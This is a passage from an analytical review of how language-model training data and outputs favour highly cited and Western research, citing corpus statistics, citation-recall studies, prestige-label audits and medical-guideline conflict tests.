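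| Code | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematics web pages | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Scientific documents therefore made up about 14% of the corpus. The true share of research is probably a bit lower, because the crawl also caught other kinds of PDF. The figure also depends on the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026), a project that reuses this corpus, recounted it with a different tokeniser and found that the PDFs make up 12.6% instead of 13.6%.

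Text from arXiv had nearly three times the weight of text from an ordinary science PDF, which favours the fields that use arXiv. Ettinger and colleagues set the weights by training many very small models on different mixtures and choosing the mixture with the best predicted results on benchmark tasks. Their benchmarks emphasised science, medicine, mathematics and code. If no benchmark question depends on highland farming, for example, this method provides no reason to give more weight to papers about it. The weights are published by topic but not by country, so an auditor would have to label a sample of documents by country and calculate the average weight for each.

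### How small losses multiply

In this invented example, prairie and highland researchers each publish 1,000 papers on maize. Each percentage is the share of the remaining papers that pass that step.

| Step | Prairie pass rate | Prairie papers left | Highland pass rate | Highland papers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working link to a PDF | 95% | 950 | 85% | 850 |
| Acceptable licence | 90% | 855 | 80% | 680 |
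| Readable text | 97% | 829 | 90% | 612 |
| English | 98% | 813 | 75% | 459 |
| Quality filter | 90% | 731 | 75% | 344 |

No step removes more than a quarter of the highland papers, so none would look scandalous on its own. But after all the steps, there are 2.1 times as many prairie papers as highland papers. If the developers then use each highland paper once and each prairie paper 1.5 times on average, because more of the prairie papers are in a favoured repository, the model is trained on 3.2 prairie papers for every highland one.

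The overall gap is the product of the gaps at each step:

gap = (95/85) × (90/80) × (97/90) × (98/75) × (90/75) × 1.5 ≈ 3.2

Multiplying the rates only works if each one is measured on the papers left after the previous step. A paper often has several problems, such as being in Spanish, badly scanned and without a licence. An auditor who measured every rate on the original 1,000 papers and multiplied them would count that paper's loss three times and exaggerate the gap.

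Paywalls on the prairie journals could also favour the highlands in the first two steps. The published counts for Olmo 3 and S2ORC combine all countries, so they show that the filters remove a lot but not which countries' papers are removed. Finding out would require tracking a list of papers labelled by country through every step.

Search tools make it fairly easy to look for a paper in the finished corpus. Infini-gram counts how often a phrase occurs in several open corpora, and OLMoTrace finds passages in Olmo's training data that match a model's output word for word. Zhong and colleagues warn that small differences in capitals or punctuation can make Infini-gram's counts inaccurate. An auditor should search for a sentence from the body of the paper as well as its title, because the corpus can contain the title without the paper itself.

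### Citation as repetition

The text of a paper usually enters a training corpus once, or a few times if there are copies, but every paper that cites it repeats its title, authors and usually its journal in the reference list. The open-access papers in S2ORC have an average of 27.6 references each, so a training set built from their full text contains far more references than papers.

A few papers get most of this repetition. In Zhong and colleagues' set of 1.92 million papers, the median paper had 7 citations, 37% had two or fewer, and about one in 780 had more than 1,000. If the corpus included every citing paper, it would contain the title of a paper with 1,000 citations 1,000 times and the median paper's title seven times.

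Removing duplicates does not undo this, because two papers that share a reference are still different documents. Even the strictest step in Olmo 3's web pipeline removes only repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, and most references are shorter.

Reference lists also partly make up for paywalls, but mainly for well-known papers. If a crawler cannot reach a famous subscription article, the model can still learn its title and authors from the open papers that cite it, and often its main finding from their summaries. A paywalled article that nobody cites is almost absent from the training data. The Matthew effect can therefore enter a corpus even when developers do not use citation counts.

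The strength of this route depends on how developers process papers. Gebhart and Funk use only the body text of their full papers, which should leave out the reference lists but keep the sentences that discuss earlier work. For Galactica, Taylor and colleagues instead marked each citation in the running text with special tokens and inserted the cited paper's title, so the model had to practise predicting citations. A reference list teaches a model who wrote what, rather than findings such as how much nitrogen maize needs.

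### Frequency and recall

Repetition matters only if it changes what a model can recall. Some of the most direct evidence that it does comes from Galactica, a language model, because Taylor and colleagues could count mentions in their own training data. They gave a version with 6.7 billion parameters the name of a machine-learning method and asked for the paper that introduced it. The model was right 14% of the time when the training data mentioned the paper once and 79% when it mentioned the paper at least 500 times. For papers that introduced datasets, accuracy rose from 1% to 82%.

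For commercial models, researchers have to use citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in the training data. To check whether this is reasonable, Zhong and colleagues searched for 6,048 papers in two open corpora, one used to train OLMo 2 and the other a public imitation of the data for Meta's first Llama model. Papers with up to four citations hardly appeared in either, and mentions generally increased with citations. The researchers then gave three models from 2024 and 2025 the titles of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. The score combined invented and missing names, with 0 for a perfect list and 1 for a completely wrong one.

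| Model | Error, 0–2 citations | Error, most-cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | above 0.98 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | above 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 0.98 | 0.17 |

Each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about 35%, after adjusting for field, year, number of authors and title length. The prompt did not allow "I don't know" as an answer, so the models might invent fewer names in ordinary use. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 reproduced the details of computer science papers almost word for word once the papers had about 1,000 citations.

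Larger models depend less on fame. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and scored whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 models whose size they knew, this formula accounted for 60% of the variation in scores:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.18 for a topic with 100 works and 0.46 for one with 100,000. Having ten times as many works on a topic raises the result about as much as doubling the size of the model.

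However, S counts the papers on a topic, not how often the model saw each one. A topic with only 32 works, such as preventing school dropout in rural areas, also gives a model few papers to choose from when it has to name ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size, scored 0.43 on that topic and 0.90 on climate change, and some of the gap may reflect the harder task. Comparing citation counts avoids this problem. The median reference that Llama 3.1 got right had 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. So the bigger model gets less-cited papers right, but 806 citations is still far above the median paper's 7.

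Information that a model fails to recall may still be in its weights. In multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o usually picked the right authors even for papers with two citations or fewer. It scored 79% after Zhong and colleagues corrected for guessing, which is surprisingly high for papers that barely appear in open corpora. The wrong options were author teams from the same field, so GPT-4o may have relied on information about the researchers' work rather than about the paper itself. When Zhong and colleagues replaced one author with a real collaborator, the score fell but stayed well above chance.

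*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted exact matches in OLMo 2's published corpus, including its academic papers. For rare facts, a classifier that used the model's internal activity scored 84%, while the model's own answers scored 54%. The difference shrank in larger models. The paper's other main comparison, between facts inside and outside the training data, is less useful because the questions about outside facts covered later news, and the researchers had removed every one that any of the models answered correctly.

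All of this evidence is correlational. Smith and colleagues note that a proper test would vary how often a topic occurs in the training data while holding the model's size fixed.

### Research at second hand

A model can learn a finding without seeing the paper. Web crawls mostly collect ordinary web pages, so they pick up a paper's abstract page more often than its PDF, according to Langlais and colleagues. They also collect news reports, clinical guidelines and course notes. Olmo 3's pretraining mix had 5.6 times as many tokens from web pages as from science PDFs. If 18% of that web text passed on research findings, the model would have got as much research from web pages as from the PDFs. The real percentage is hard to measure because a search for a paper will miss a news report that explains the result without giving the title or authors.

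Wikipedia makes up only 0.04% of the tokens, but developers often use it again later in training. In a shorter second stage, Ettinger and colleagues used 3 billion tokens of questions and answers generated from Wikipedia, more than the 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia itself in the first stage. The second stage also had 5.9 billion tokens of study flashcards made from Reddit posts and 5 billion from science PDFs.

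Each of these routes has its own skew. The lung cancer guidelines that Pallari and colleagues studied under-cited Chinese papers, so a model trained on guidelines would encounter Chinese research less often than one trained on the papers. Textbooks may favour the United States, judging by the teaching material in Galactica's corpus, which included LibreTexts, MIT's course notes and Khan Academy, all American. Second-hand sources can also correct a skew, if a local newspaper or ministry website reports research that the indexes don't list.

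### What nobody outside can check

The companies behind the leading commercial models do not disclose their training data. Many training corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but Zhong and colleagues point out that developers filter it so heavily that outsiders can learn little from the archive about a model's training data. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company paid for subscription journals, which languages its research papers are in, or how much weight those papers had in training.

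Open corpora may therefore overstate or understate the skew in commercial models' training data. The big commercial chatbots work in dozens of languages, so their developers cannot have removed everything that isn't in English, and language filtering may have removed less of other countries' research than it did in Olmo 3. But a company that bought access to the largest publishers' journals would have added mostly research that was already well represented.

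Questioning a model gives only limited evidence of what it was trained on. If it can reproduce an obscure paper's title and authors, they probably appeared somewhere in its training data, though perhaps only in another paper's reference list. If it can't, the paper may be missing from the data, or the model may just fail to reproduce it. Even with a fully open corpus, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) caution in *OLMoTrace* that finding a model's words in a training document does not mean the document caused the answer.

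## Testing which research a model recalls and how it rates it

Researchers can study a model's behaviour without seeing its training data. They can ask it to name papers or scholars from memory and see which it recalls. They can also show it the same work under different labels, such as the names of two universities, and see whether its judgement changes. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. It might never mention the highland maize trials unprompted but assess them fairly when shown them, or it might recall them but trust them less because of who ran them.

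### Naming references from memory

For *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (NAACL 2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues replaced the in-text citations in 166 machine-learning papers with anonymous markers. They gave GPT-4 each paper's authors, abstract and introduction and asked it to suggest a reference for each marker without searching. The test covered 3,066 references. All 166 papers had appeared online after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their reference lists.

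Over five runs, 64% of the suggestions matched a real paper in Semantic Scholar. Those papers had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the references the authors had used. Only about 7% of the suggestions were the paper the authors had cited at that point, though a passage often has more than one suitable reference. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results, but their training data may have included the papers.

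Machine learning is unusual in having a few papers that almost everyone cites. Algaba, Holst and colleagues repeated the test across the sciences and humanities in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (April 2025). They sampled 10,000 papers published between 1999 and 2021 in highly ranked journals. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked it to suggest as many references as the paper contained, 274,951 in all. About 43% of its suggestions matched a real publication. Of these, about 90% were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were among the top 1%.

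GPT-4o's suggested references were in the top 1% of publications more than twice as often as the papers' real references were. The real reference lists are a better baseline than random selection, which would put only 1% of suggestions in the top 1%, because researchers don't cite at random.

### Counting only the references that exist

Both studies had to leave out the citation counts of invented references, which don't have any. In the larger study that removed 57% of the suggestions, and this alone could make a model appear to prefer famous papers. Suppose a paper has ten references with these citation counts:

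5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 150, 300, 600, 1,200, 2,400

The median is 115. If a model cites the same ten papers but garbles the references to the six least cited, the database will recognise only the other four, whose median is 900. An analyst would then report a gap of 785 citations, even though the model and the authors cited the same papers.

One solution is to compare the four recognised suggestions with the four most-cited real references, which gives 900 against 900. Algaba and colleagues did this for each of their 10,000 papers, and GPT-4o's suggestions still had the higher median. The check is demanding because it compares the model's suggestions with only the most-cited references in each real list.

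In the NAACL study, Algaba and colleagues compared each recognised suggestion with the real reference at the same point in the text. The citation gap fell only from 1,326 to 1,257. The real references did have the fewest citations at the points where GPT-4 invented something, but this effect was too small to explain the gap. The gap also remained when they compared papers from the same period, or adjusted for title length, number of authors and place of publication.

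These checks cannot separate preference from poor memory. GPT-4o may name famous papers because it favors them as citations, or because they appeared in so many reference lists that they are the only ones it can name accurately. A user who asks for reading suggestions gets the same result either way, but the difference matters to a developer because a search tool could fix the memory problem without changing the preference.

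### How else the lists differ

In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) built two networks for each paper in the 10,000-paper experiment, showing which references cite each other in the real list and in GPT-4o's. Software trained to tell the two apart using only the networks' shape was right 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was 93% accurate at telling GPT-4o's lists from references shuffled at random within a field. GPT-4o's references therefore connect to each other much as an expert's do.

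When the software could also use numerical summaries of titles and abstracts, its accuracy in separating GPT-4o's reference lists from the real ones rose to 93%. This shows that the lists differ in content, but not how. The difference could involve topics or regions, or simply the shorter titles that the April 2025 study had already found among GPT-4o's suggestions.

Mobini and colleagues repeated the work with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model. They dropped about 780 of GPT-4o's lists because they contained no real references, but only about 90 of Claude's. Claude's lists were also somewhat harder to tell from human ones, though still distinguishable. A simpler classifier that used the text separated them from human lists 77% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-4o's.

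The preference for famous papers also depends on why a model is citing. In *Citing Less Critically*, six models had to reconstruct missing sentences, with references, in 1,746 papers on language processing. The models' references exceeded the human authors' references in citation count by the widest margin in sentences that supported a claim. The margin was much smaller in sentences that criticised earlier work or contrasted it with the new paper, and there Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-72B chose papers with fewer citations than the human authors did.

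Critical sentences made up 11–17% of the models' output, compared with 19% of the original human sentences. When the human sentence was critical, the models' version was also critical only 35–51% of the time. This affects framing more than recall, since a disputed finding can look settled if a summary cites the original paper and leaves out the objections.

### From well-cited papers to regions

A model that favours highly cited papers can under-represent a region without selecting papers by region. Suppose prairie researchers wrote 800 of 1,000 papers on maize and highland researchers wrote the other 200. If eight of the ten most-cited papers come from the prairie, a model that names only those ten gives the prairie 80% of its references, the same as its share of the literature. If all ten come from the prairie, the model names no highland papers, even though it selected papers only by citation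 count.

Since the United States and a few other countries receive more citations than their subject matter predicts, the second case is probably closer to reality in many fields. As one hint of this, Algaba and colleagues found that GPT-4o's real suggestions were more often linked to grants from major funders such as the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation. But those grants also support many highly cited papers, so the link may only reflect the model's preference for highly cited work.

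Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, tested directly whether models prefer scholars from some countries over others. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4, a Chinese model, to name 50 important scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence, then compared the answers with lists of leading scholars compiled from citation counts and their own screening. The models did not name significantly more scholars from developed countries than these lists contained. All three named slightly more from developing countries, but the difference could easily be chance.

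This is useful evidence against a strong additional tilt, at least in AI research, but much weaker evidence that the models represent countries fairly. The comparison lists came largely from citation counts, so a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce any regional skew in the citations. The test also included few scholars and could have missed a moderate difference. It defined "developed" countries as those with a very high score on the Human Development Index. That puts China among the developing countries, so a good result for developing countries in AI may mostly reflect China's.

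Tian and colleagues started with broader topics, including AI in healthcare, but dropped them because most of the papers the models suggested were fake. The test therefore covers the areas where the models knew the literature best. A regional skew might well be larger where the models know less.

The study is also inconsistent about citations. According to the abstract, the models tend to recommend more-cited papers, but the results reject that hypothesis because the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than the hand-picked important ones. Both statements could be true if they use different baselines, since a paper can have far more citations than most papers in its field and still have fewer than the field's 50 classics.

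### Recalling researchers in eight regions

Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, covered more of the world by asking about researchers instead of papers. They sampled ten disciplines in each of eight regions, choosing ten researchers from the most-cited quarter and ten from the least-cited quarter of each group. After dropping four they could not find in OpenAlex, they had 1,596. They then asked three models to list each researcher's main coauthors without searching.

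The score is the share of known coauthors that the model named:

score = (coauthors in the database whose surname the model gave) ÷ (coauthors in the database)

If a database lists ten coauthors and the model gives six of their surnames, the score is 0.6. OpenAlex listed an average of 172 coauthors per researcher, while Google Scholar, where researchers manage their own profiles, listed 15. Kalhor and Mashhadi therefore calculated the OpenAlex scores by dividing by the smaller of the two totals.

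They counted two surnames as the same if they were more than 60% alike. This allows for spelling differences, but it also matches "Wang" with "Yang" and "Li" with "Liu", so some matches are coincidental. The last two columns of the table use a stricter threshold of 90%.

| Model (OpenAlex scores) | Highly cited | Little cited | Highly cited, strict | Little cited, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
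| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Strict matching cuts every score by more than half but increases the relative advantage of highly cited researchers. For DeepSeek R1, the ratio of their score to that of little-cited researchers rises from 2 to 3.3. Loose matching had evidently inflated the little-cited group's scores considerably.

Kalhor and Mashhadi found that, with OpenAlex as the database, DeepSeek R1 and Mixtral recalled highly cited researchers significantly better than less cited ones in every discipline and region. With Google Scholar, the exceptions were that DeepSeek R1 showed no significant gap in clinical medicine and only a weak one in Sub-Saharan Africa, and Mixtral showed only a weak one in North Africa. Llama 4 Scout had a different pattern, with a significant gap in Sub-Saharan Africa on both databases. Because the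 exceptions change with the model and the database, they are weak evidence that any region does well.

They interpret the smaller gaps as a sign that the models' training data represented little-cited African researchers relatively well. That's possible, but the gap would also be small if a model did badly with both groups. A model that scored 0.05 for each group in a region would show no gap, but it would be of no use to anyone there. The highly cited group in Africa may also have had fewer citations than its counterpart in North America, which would leave a smaller difference between the African groups to detect.

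The scoring has the same weakness as counting only references that exist. Kalhor and Mashhadi removed answers in which the model said it could not help or gave a list that the databases did not support. If models fail more often for researchers in Africa, removing these answers makes recall there look better than it was. A comparison between regions should count them as zeros. A better test would also match researchers across regions by citation count, so that an agronomist in Nairobi with 500 citations is compared with one in Iowa with about as many.

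Models' advice to students shows a clearer skew by country. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) tested which universities Llama, Gemma and Mistral models recommend. Llama 3.1 8B covered the most countries, at 48%, while Gemma covered 17.4%. India scored zero on the study's measure of representation for every model. However, models can learn about universities from rankings, news and advertising, so these results are weak evidence of how they recall research.

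### The same paper under another name

To test how a model rates research, an experimenter can show it the same paper each time and change only the paper's stated origin. Recall then doesn't affect the comparison, and any consistent change in the score must come from the stated origin.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, gave Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. A quarter had been rejected, and the rest were split equally among three levels of acceptance. Each model scored every paper from 0 to 10, first on its own and then with one added sentence about where it came from. Calling the source a "world-leading lab" raised the average score by 0.25 points, while calling it a "lesser-known institution" lowered the average by 0.72.

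Averaged over the two models, the penalty was 2.9 times the bonus. The paper reports a ratio of more than four, which fits Gemini's figures (+0.21 and −0.85) better than GPT's (+0.29 and −0.59). Both effects occurred among rejected papers as well as the best ones.

The asymmetry may mean that the models treated an unlabelled paper as if it came from a fairly prestigious place, so the favourable label added little. Prestige would then be part of the default. But "lesser-known" might also be a stronger criticism than "world-leading" is a compliment. The models may have recognised some of the papers, which were all public by then, in which case the unlabelled versions weren't anonymous. And since the label appeared in the instructions, the models may have taken it as a hint about how to score.

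Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, used a more realistic label, the affiliation line on the paper. They gave GPT-4o-mini ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, under invented author names at four American universities. Two were prestigious (Harvard and Stanford) and two were less prestigious (Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus). The model acted as both an editor and a reviewer, giving 402,500 responses in total.

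Papers from the two less prestigious universities scored 1.0% lower with the editor and 0.6% lower with the reviewer. On a paper that would otherwise score 85 out of 100, either difference is less than one point. The reviewer recommended rejection 7.2% of the time instead of 6.7%, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Differences by the authors' apparent gender or race were at most 0.3% of the score.

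These effects are much smaller than the 0.72 points out of 10 that Wang and colleagues found. The studies used different models and different labels. The label "lesser-known institution" states that the source has low standing, while a model given "Bridgewater State University" would have to infer that from the name. All ten papers had also passed peer review at a selective journal. Howell and colleagues expect a larger penalty for borderline papers, where a small change in the score can alter the decision.

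Before the experiment, the researchers found that GPT-4o-mini could name who had actually written six of the ten papers, even though the published versions appeared after its training data ended. The model had presumably learned the names from working papers and news coverage. The researchers rewrote titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised them. If a journal uses a model as a reviewer, removing the names from a manuscript may therefore not hide who wrote it, especially if the authors are well known.

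Neither audit varied the author's country, so their results on prestige don't show how models treat research from different regions. Howell and colleagues' audit included Chinese and Indian names, but always at American universities. A penalty for unfamiliar universities would probably affect many institutions in Africa, Asia and Latin America, but a model might treat an unknown American college differently from the leading university in Kenya.

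*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) summarises an earlier study in which a language model tended to give higher quality scores to papers with authors from large Western countries. The study did not involve swapping labels. The model was given only titles and abstracts, so the difference presumably came from the papers' topics, style or quality, but the study could not show which.

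Thelwall had two models score 73,489 health and life science articles, all from one publisher. The newer model, GPT-OSS-120B, tended to give higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to surveys and studies of patients and students. Abstracts that used the word "we" also scored higher. The differences by topic could lead to low scores for a country whose researchers mostly run hospital studies and surveys, even if the country is never mentioned.

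The molecular biology papers might really be better. But the two models disagreed systematically about which topics deserved higher scores, so at least one must be biased on some topics.

### Choosing who gets help

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) did vary the country, and its result seems to contradict the prestige audits. Five models played a professor who could share a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's own CV with only one of two people. The two had the same academic rank, but one came from the Global North and the other from the Global South. The experiment paired each of 32 Northern countries with each of 80 Southern ones, in both orders, for a total of 307,200 prompts.

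The list of Southern countries came from NORRAG, an education policy network. It included some rich countries, such as Singapore and Qatar, and some European Union members, such as Romania. The last column of the table estimates how often a model would choose the Southern person if both countries had the same income per head.

| Model | Chose the Southern person | Estimate at equal income |
|---|---|---|
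| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11–13% |

The three large commercial models favoured the South, and the two small open ones favoured the North. Income explains most of the large models' preference. They chose people from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda almost every time, and people from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates much less often. At equal income, Claude had no clear preference and GPT-4o leaned towards the North. But the equal-income estimate depends on a small share of the data, because the Southern country was richer in only 6.3% of the pairs.

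Income had little effect on the two small models' choices, but the order of the names mattered. Llama chose whoever came first in 75% of all prompts. Averaging over both orders largely removes this effect, and both models still favoured the North. It isn't clear whether their size, their training data or lighter post-training is responsible. This matters in practice because models this small can run on a laptop or phone and could end up answering email.

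None of these preferences appeared in a pilot where each model received a single email from one person. Every model approved every request, whatever the country. The pilot couldn't reveal a weak preference because every request was approved, but it suggests that country makes no difference in the ordinary case of one person asking for one paper. In the main prompts, Claude refused to choose 3.3% of the time, usually explaining that deciding by nationality would be discriminatory.

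The experiment measures who gets help, not whose findings a model rates as credible. A professor could send her only spare copy of an article to a student in Ethiopia because he has no library access, and still trust a result from Harvard more. The models' stated reasons fit this distinction. They mentioned limited resources and barriers to access when they chose the Southern person, and strong academic traditions and research systems when they chose the Northern one. AlDahoul and colleagues caution that the models gave these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not have produced the choices.

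Still, a model that assumes research in poor countries is under-resourced could give a researcher there extra help when she asks for a paper and a lower score when she submits one. The extra help from large models therefore doesn't show that they would treat her results as equal to anyone else's. To test that, an experimenter could attribute the same nitrogen trial to a university in a poor country or a rich one, and ask how much fertiliser a farmer should use. If the recommendation changed with the university while the field, soil and data stayed the same, the model would be discounting the finding because of its source.

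### Whether model-assisted citing changes the record

If researchers cite the papers that models suggest, future models could learn from a literature even more concentrated on famous papers. The recall tests make this look likely, but in those tests the models worked alone. A researcher can reject a model's suggestions, search for other papers or use the model only to polish sentences.

So far, studies of researchers who use these tools mostly find the opposite. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compared authors' references before and after they began using language models, with non-users as a control group. Users became 11.9% more likely to cite books. The works they cited were about four and a half months younger and had 2.3% fewer citations, perhaps partly because newer works have had less time to be cited. In a similar comparison, *LLM assisted writing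 deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that papers written with a model's help had more references, on more varied topics, than other recent papers. It notes that some of the extra references may have little to do with the argument.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examined invented references that had made it into real papers unchecked. Where the named authors existed, they had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references from the same month and field. These invented references put prominent researchers' names into more documents that future models may learn from, even though they can't raise a real paper's citation count.

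The difference probably arises because checking references weakens the influence of the model's preference. An author who looks up each suggested paper will drop the invented ones and often find newer or more relevant work. Authors who had never published were much more likely to include invented references, which suggests that the loop is strongest among people with the least experience of the literature.

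These studies measured fame, age and topic, but not country, and the effect on countries could go either way. In *Citing Less Critically*, human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7–10% of the time, while models did so at most 1.6% of the time. The coauthor network behind those figures covered only about a quarter of the human citations and missed many researchers outside Western institutions. If the pattern holds more widely, models could introduce well-connected groups to outsiders' work. But in a country with few researchers in a field, an author and their collaborators may write most of the local papers, and a model that leaves them out would omit much of the local research from the reference list.

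## Testing whose norms and framings a model assumes

A model may recall research from many countries but still answer open questions by the rules of one. Medical guidelines are useful for testing this where they differ between countries, as they often do even when their writers have read the same trials. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, give the example of osteoporosis. In American guidelines, the tool for estimating a patient's fracture risk uses about ten variables, while the one in German-speaking countries uses more than 50. If a doctor asks a chatbot how to estimate this risk but doesn't say where she works, the answer may show which country's method the model uses by default.

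### The conflict test

A conflict test uses such disagreements deliberately:

1. Find questions on which equally authoritative sources in different countries give incompatible answers.
2. Ask each question without naming a country or source, and record which source the answer matches.
3. Ask again, naming the source to follow.
4. Ask once more with the text of that source attached.

In the maize example, suppose the prairie and highland farm services each recommend the best rate from their own trials, 150 and 60 kilograms respectively. A model that answers 150 when the question names no place, and 60 when told to follow the highland service, has learned both figures and uses the prairie one by default. If it answers 150 both times, it may not have learned the highland figure, or it may not be following the instruction. Attaching the highland service's leaflet helps distinguish these explanations.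 If the answer changes to 60, the model could already follow the instruction but lacked the figure.

Unlike a survey of a model's values, this test has a published answer to compare each response with.

### Thirty decisions about scans

Bazerbachi and colleagues applied all four steps to neuroradiology, the imaging of the brain and spine. Two neuroradiologists at Lille University Hospital in France searched hospital cases for situations in which an American medical society and one elsewhere gave conflicting advice about whether to scan, which type of scan to use, when to do it or how to set up the machine. In stroke care, for example, American protocols start with a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding so that doctors can give clot-dissolving drugs, while French protocols emphasise early MRI, which shows more about the cause and likely outcome. Hospitals organise their staff and equipment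 around one approach or the other.

The researchers wrote 30 fictitious cases, each comparing an American recommendation with one from France, the United Kingdom, Canada or a European society. In March and April 2025 they tested GPT-o3 from OpenAI, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek R1 from China on these cases. All figures in the table are out of 30.

| Prompt | What the table counts | GPT-o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
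|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline named, in English | Sided with the US | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| No guideline named, in French | Sided with the US | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| US guideline named | Correct | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Other guideline named | Correct | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Other guideline named, with web search | Correct | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| Other guideline named, with its text attached | Correct | 27 | 24 | 26 |

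With no guideline named, each model gave the American answer in 90% of cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 97%, so the preference is clear even though 30 cases are too few to measure it precisely. Neither asking in French nor using a French or Chinese model made much difference.

Even when told which guideline to follow, the models were right in 77–87% of cases if the guideline was American and in only 30–37% if it was not. A doctor in Lille who asks for the French recommendation by name would therefore still usually get the wrong answer.

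Attaching the guideline raised the score for non-American guidelines to 80–90%. The models could evidently apply these guidelines when given the text, so most of the earlier failures probably came from not recalling what the guidelines recommend. Across all guidelines, American and non-American, accuracy with the text attached was 95% for GPT-o3, 90% for DeepSeek R1 and 87% for Mistral Large. The abstract gives the figure as above 90% for all models, but only GPT-o3 exceeded 90%. With web search instead, overall accuracy was lower, at 85% for GPT-o3, 73% for Mistral Large and 65% for DeepSeek R1.

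Some of these gains may come from how the researchers accessed the models. They sent the plain questions through the companies' programming interfaces but tested search and attachments on the public chat websites, to imitate use in a clinic. A website can run a different version of the model, add its own instructions or detect that the user is in France. The comparison between search and attachments is more reliable because the researchers tested both on the websites.

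The team later tested MedGemma 1.5, a small Google model specialised in medicine and released in January 2026. When the prompt named no guideline, its answers matched the American guideline in 19 of the 30 English cases and the non-American one in none. The other 11 matched neither. When told to follow a non-American guideline, it was right in only one of 30 cases. Medical training didn't remove the American default here, although MedGemma is also far smaller than the other three models.

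The study doesn't cover guidelines from Africa, Asia or Latin America, because the researchers considered only those published in English or French and ended up with American, Canadian and European ones. The three main models are also well over a year old. Newer models may have learned more of the guidelines, so applying the 27 out of 30 result to current chatbots would require repeating the test.

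### When the model knows the country

Antibiotic guidelines rightly differ between countries, because their writers take local drug resistance into account. Nguyen, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *GP or ChatGPT?*, gave six models 24 short cases from general practice and named the country each time. They compared the answers with the national guidelines of the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Norway. The table gives the range from the worst model to the best.

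| Country named | Right antibiotic | Right dose and duration | Right guideline cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50–100% | 0–75% | 29–100% |
| United Kingdom | 50–100% | 8–92% | 4–96% |
| Ireland | 58–100% | 0–50% | 4–54% |
| Norway | 50–67% | 0–17% | 0–13% |

The models did well on the medicine that countries share. For Norway, all six got 96% of the diagnoses right and decided correctly whether to prescribe an antibiotic in 92–96% of cases. They failed on the details that Norway decides for itself. Four general practitioners, one from each country, answered the same cases and got the dose and duration right 50–75% of the time.

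Irish guidelines are in English, but ChatGPT cited the right one in only 8% of Irish cases, compared with 96% of British ones. Models can apparently have trouble recalling a small country's guidelines even when they are in English, so the Norwegian language may not fully explain the results for Norway. Models also did not always do best on American cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the dose and duration right in 92% of British cases and 50% of American ones.

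The percentages for drugs and doses are all multiples of one twelfth, presumably because only 12 of the cases called for an antibiotic, so one case moves a score by about eight points. The paper dates the tests to August 2025, five months after it was published, but August 2024 is more likely given the models. The paper also doesn't report whether the wrong Norwegian answers matched American guidelines. The results therefore show that the models knew little about Norwegian prescribing, but they are weaker evidence of what the models assume by default.

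Results for bowel cancer screening are less clear-cut. In April 2025, Zeng, Steinke and colleagues (2025), in *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*, put 54 cases to ChatGPT-4.5 from four countries. The answers were fully correct in 50% of cases for Canada, 63% for Italy, 41% for Romania and 56% for the United Kingdom. Asking in Italian or Romanian instead of English made almost no difference.

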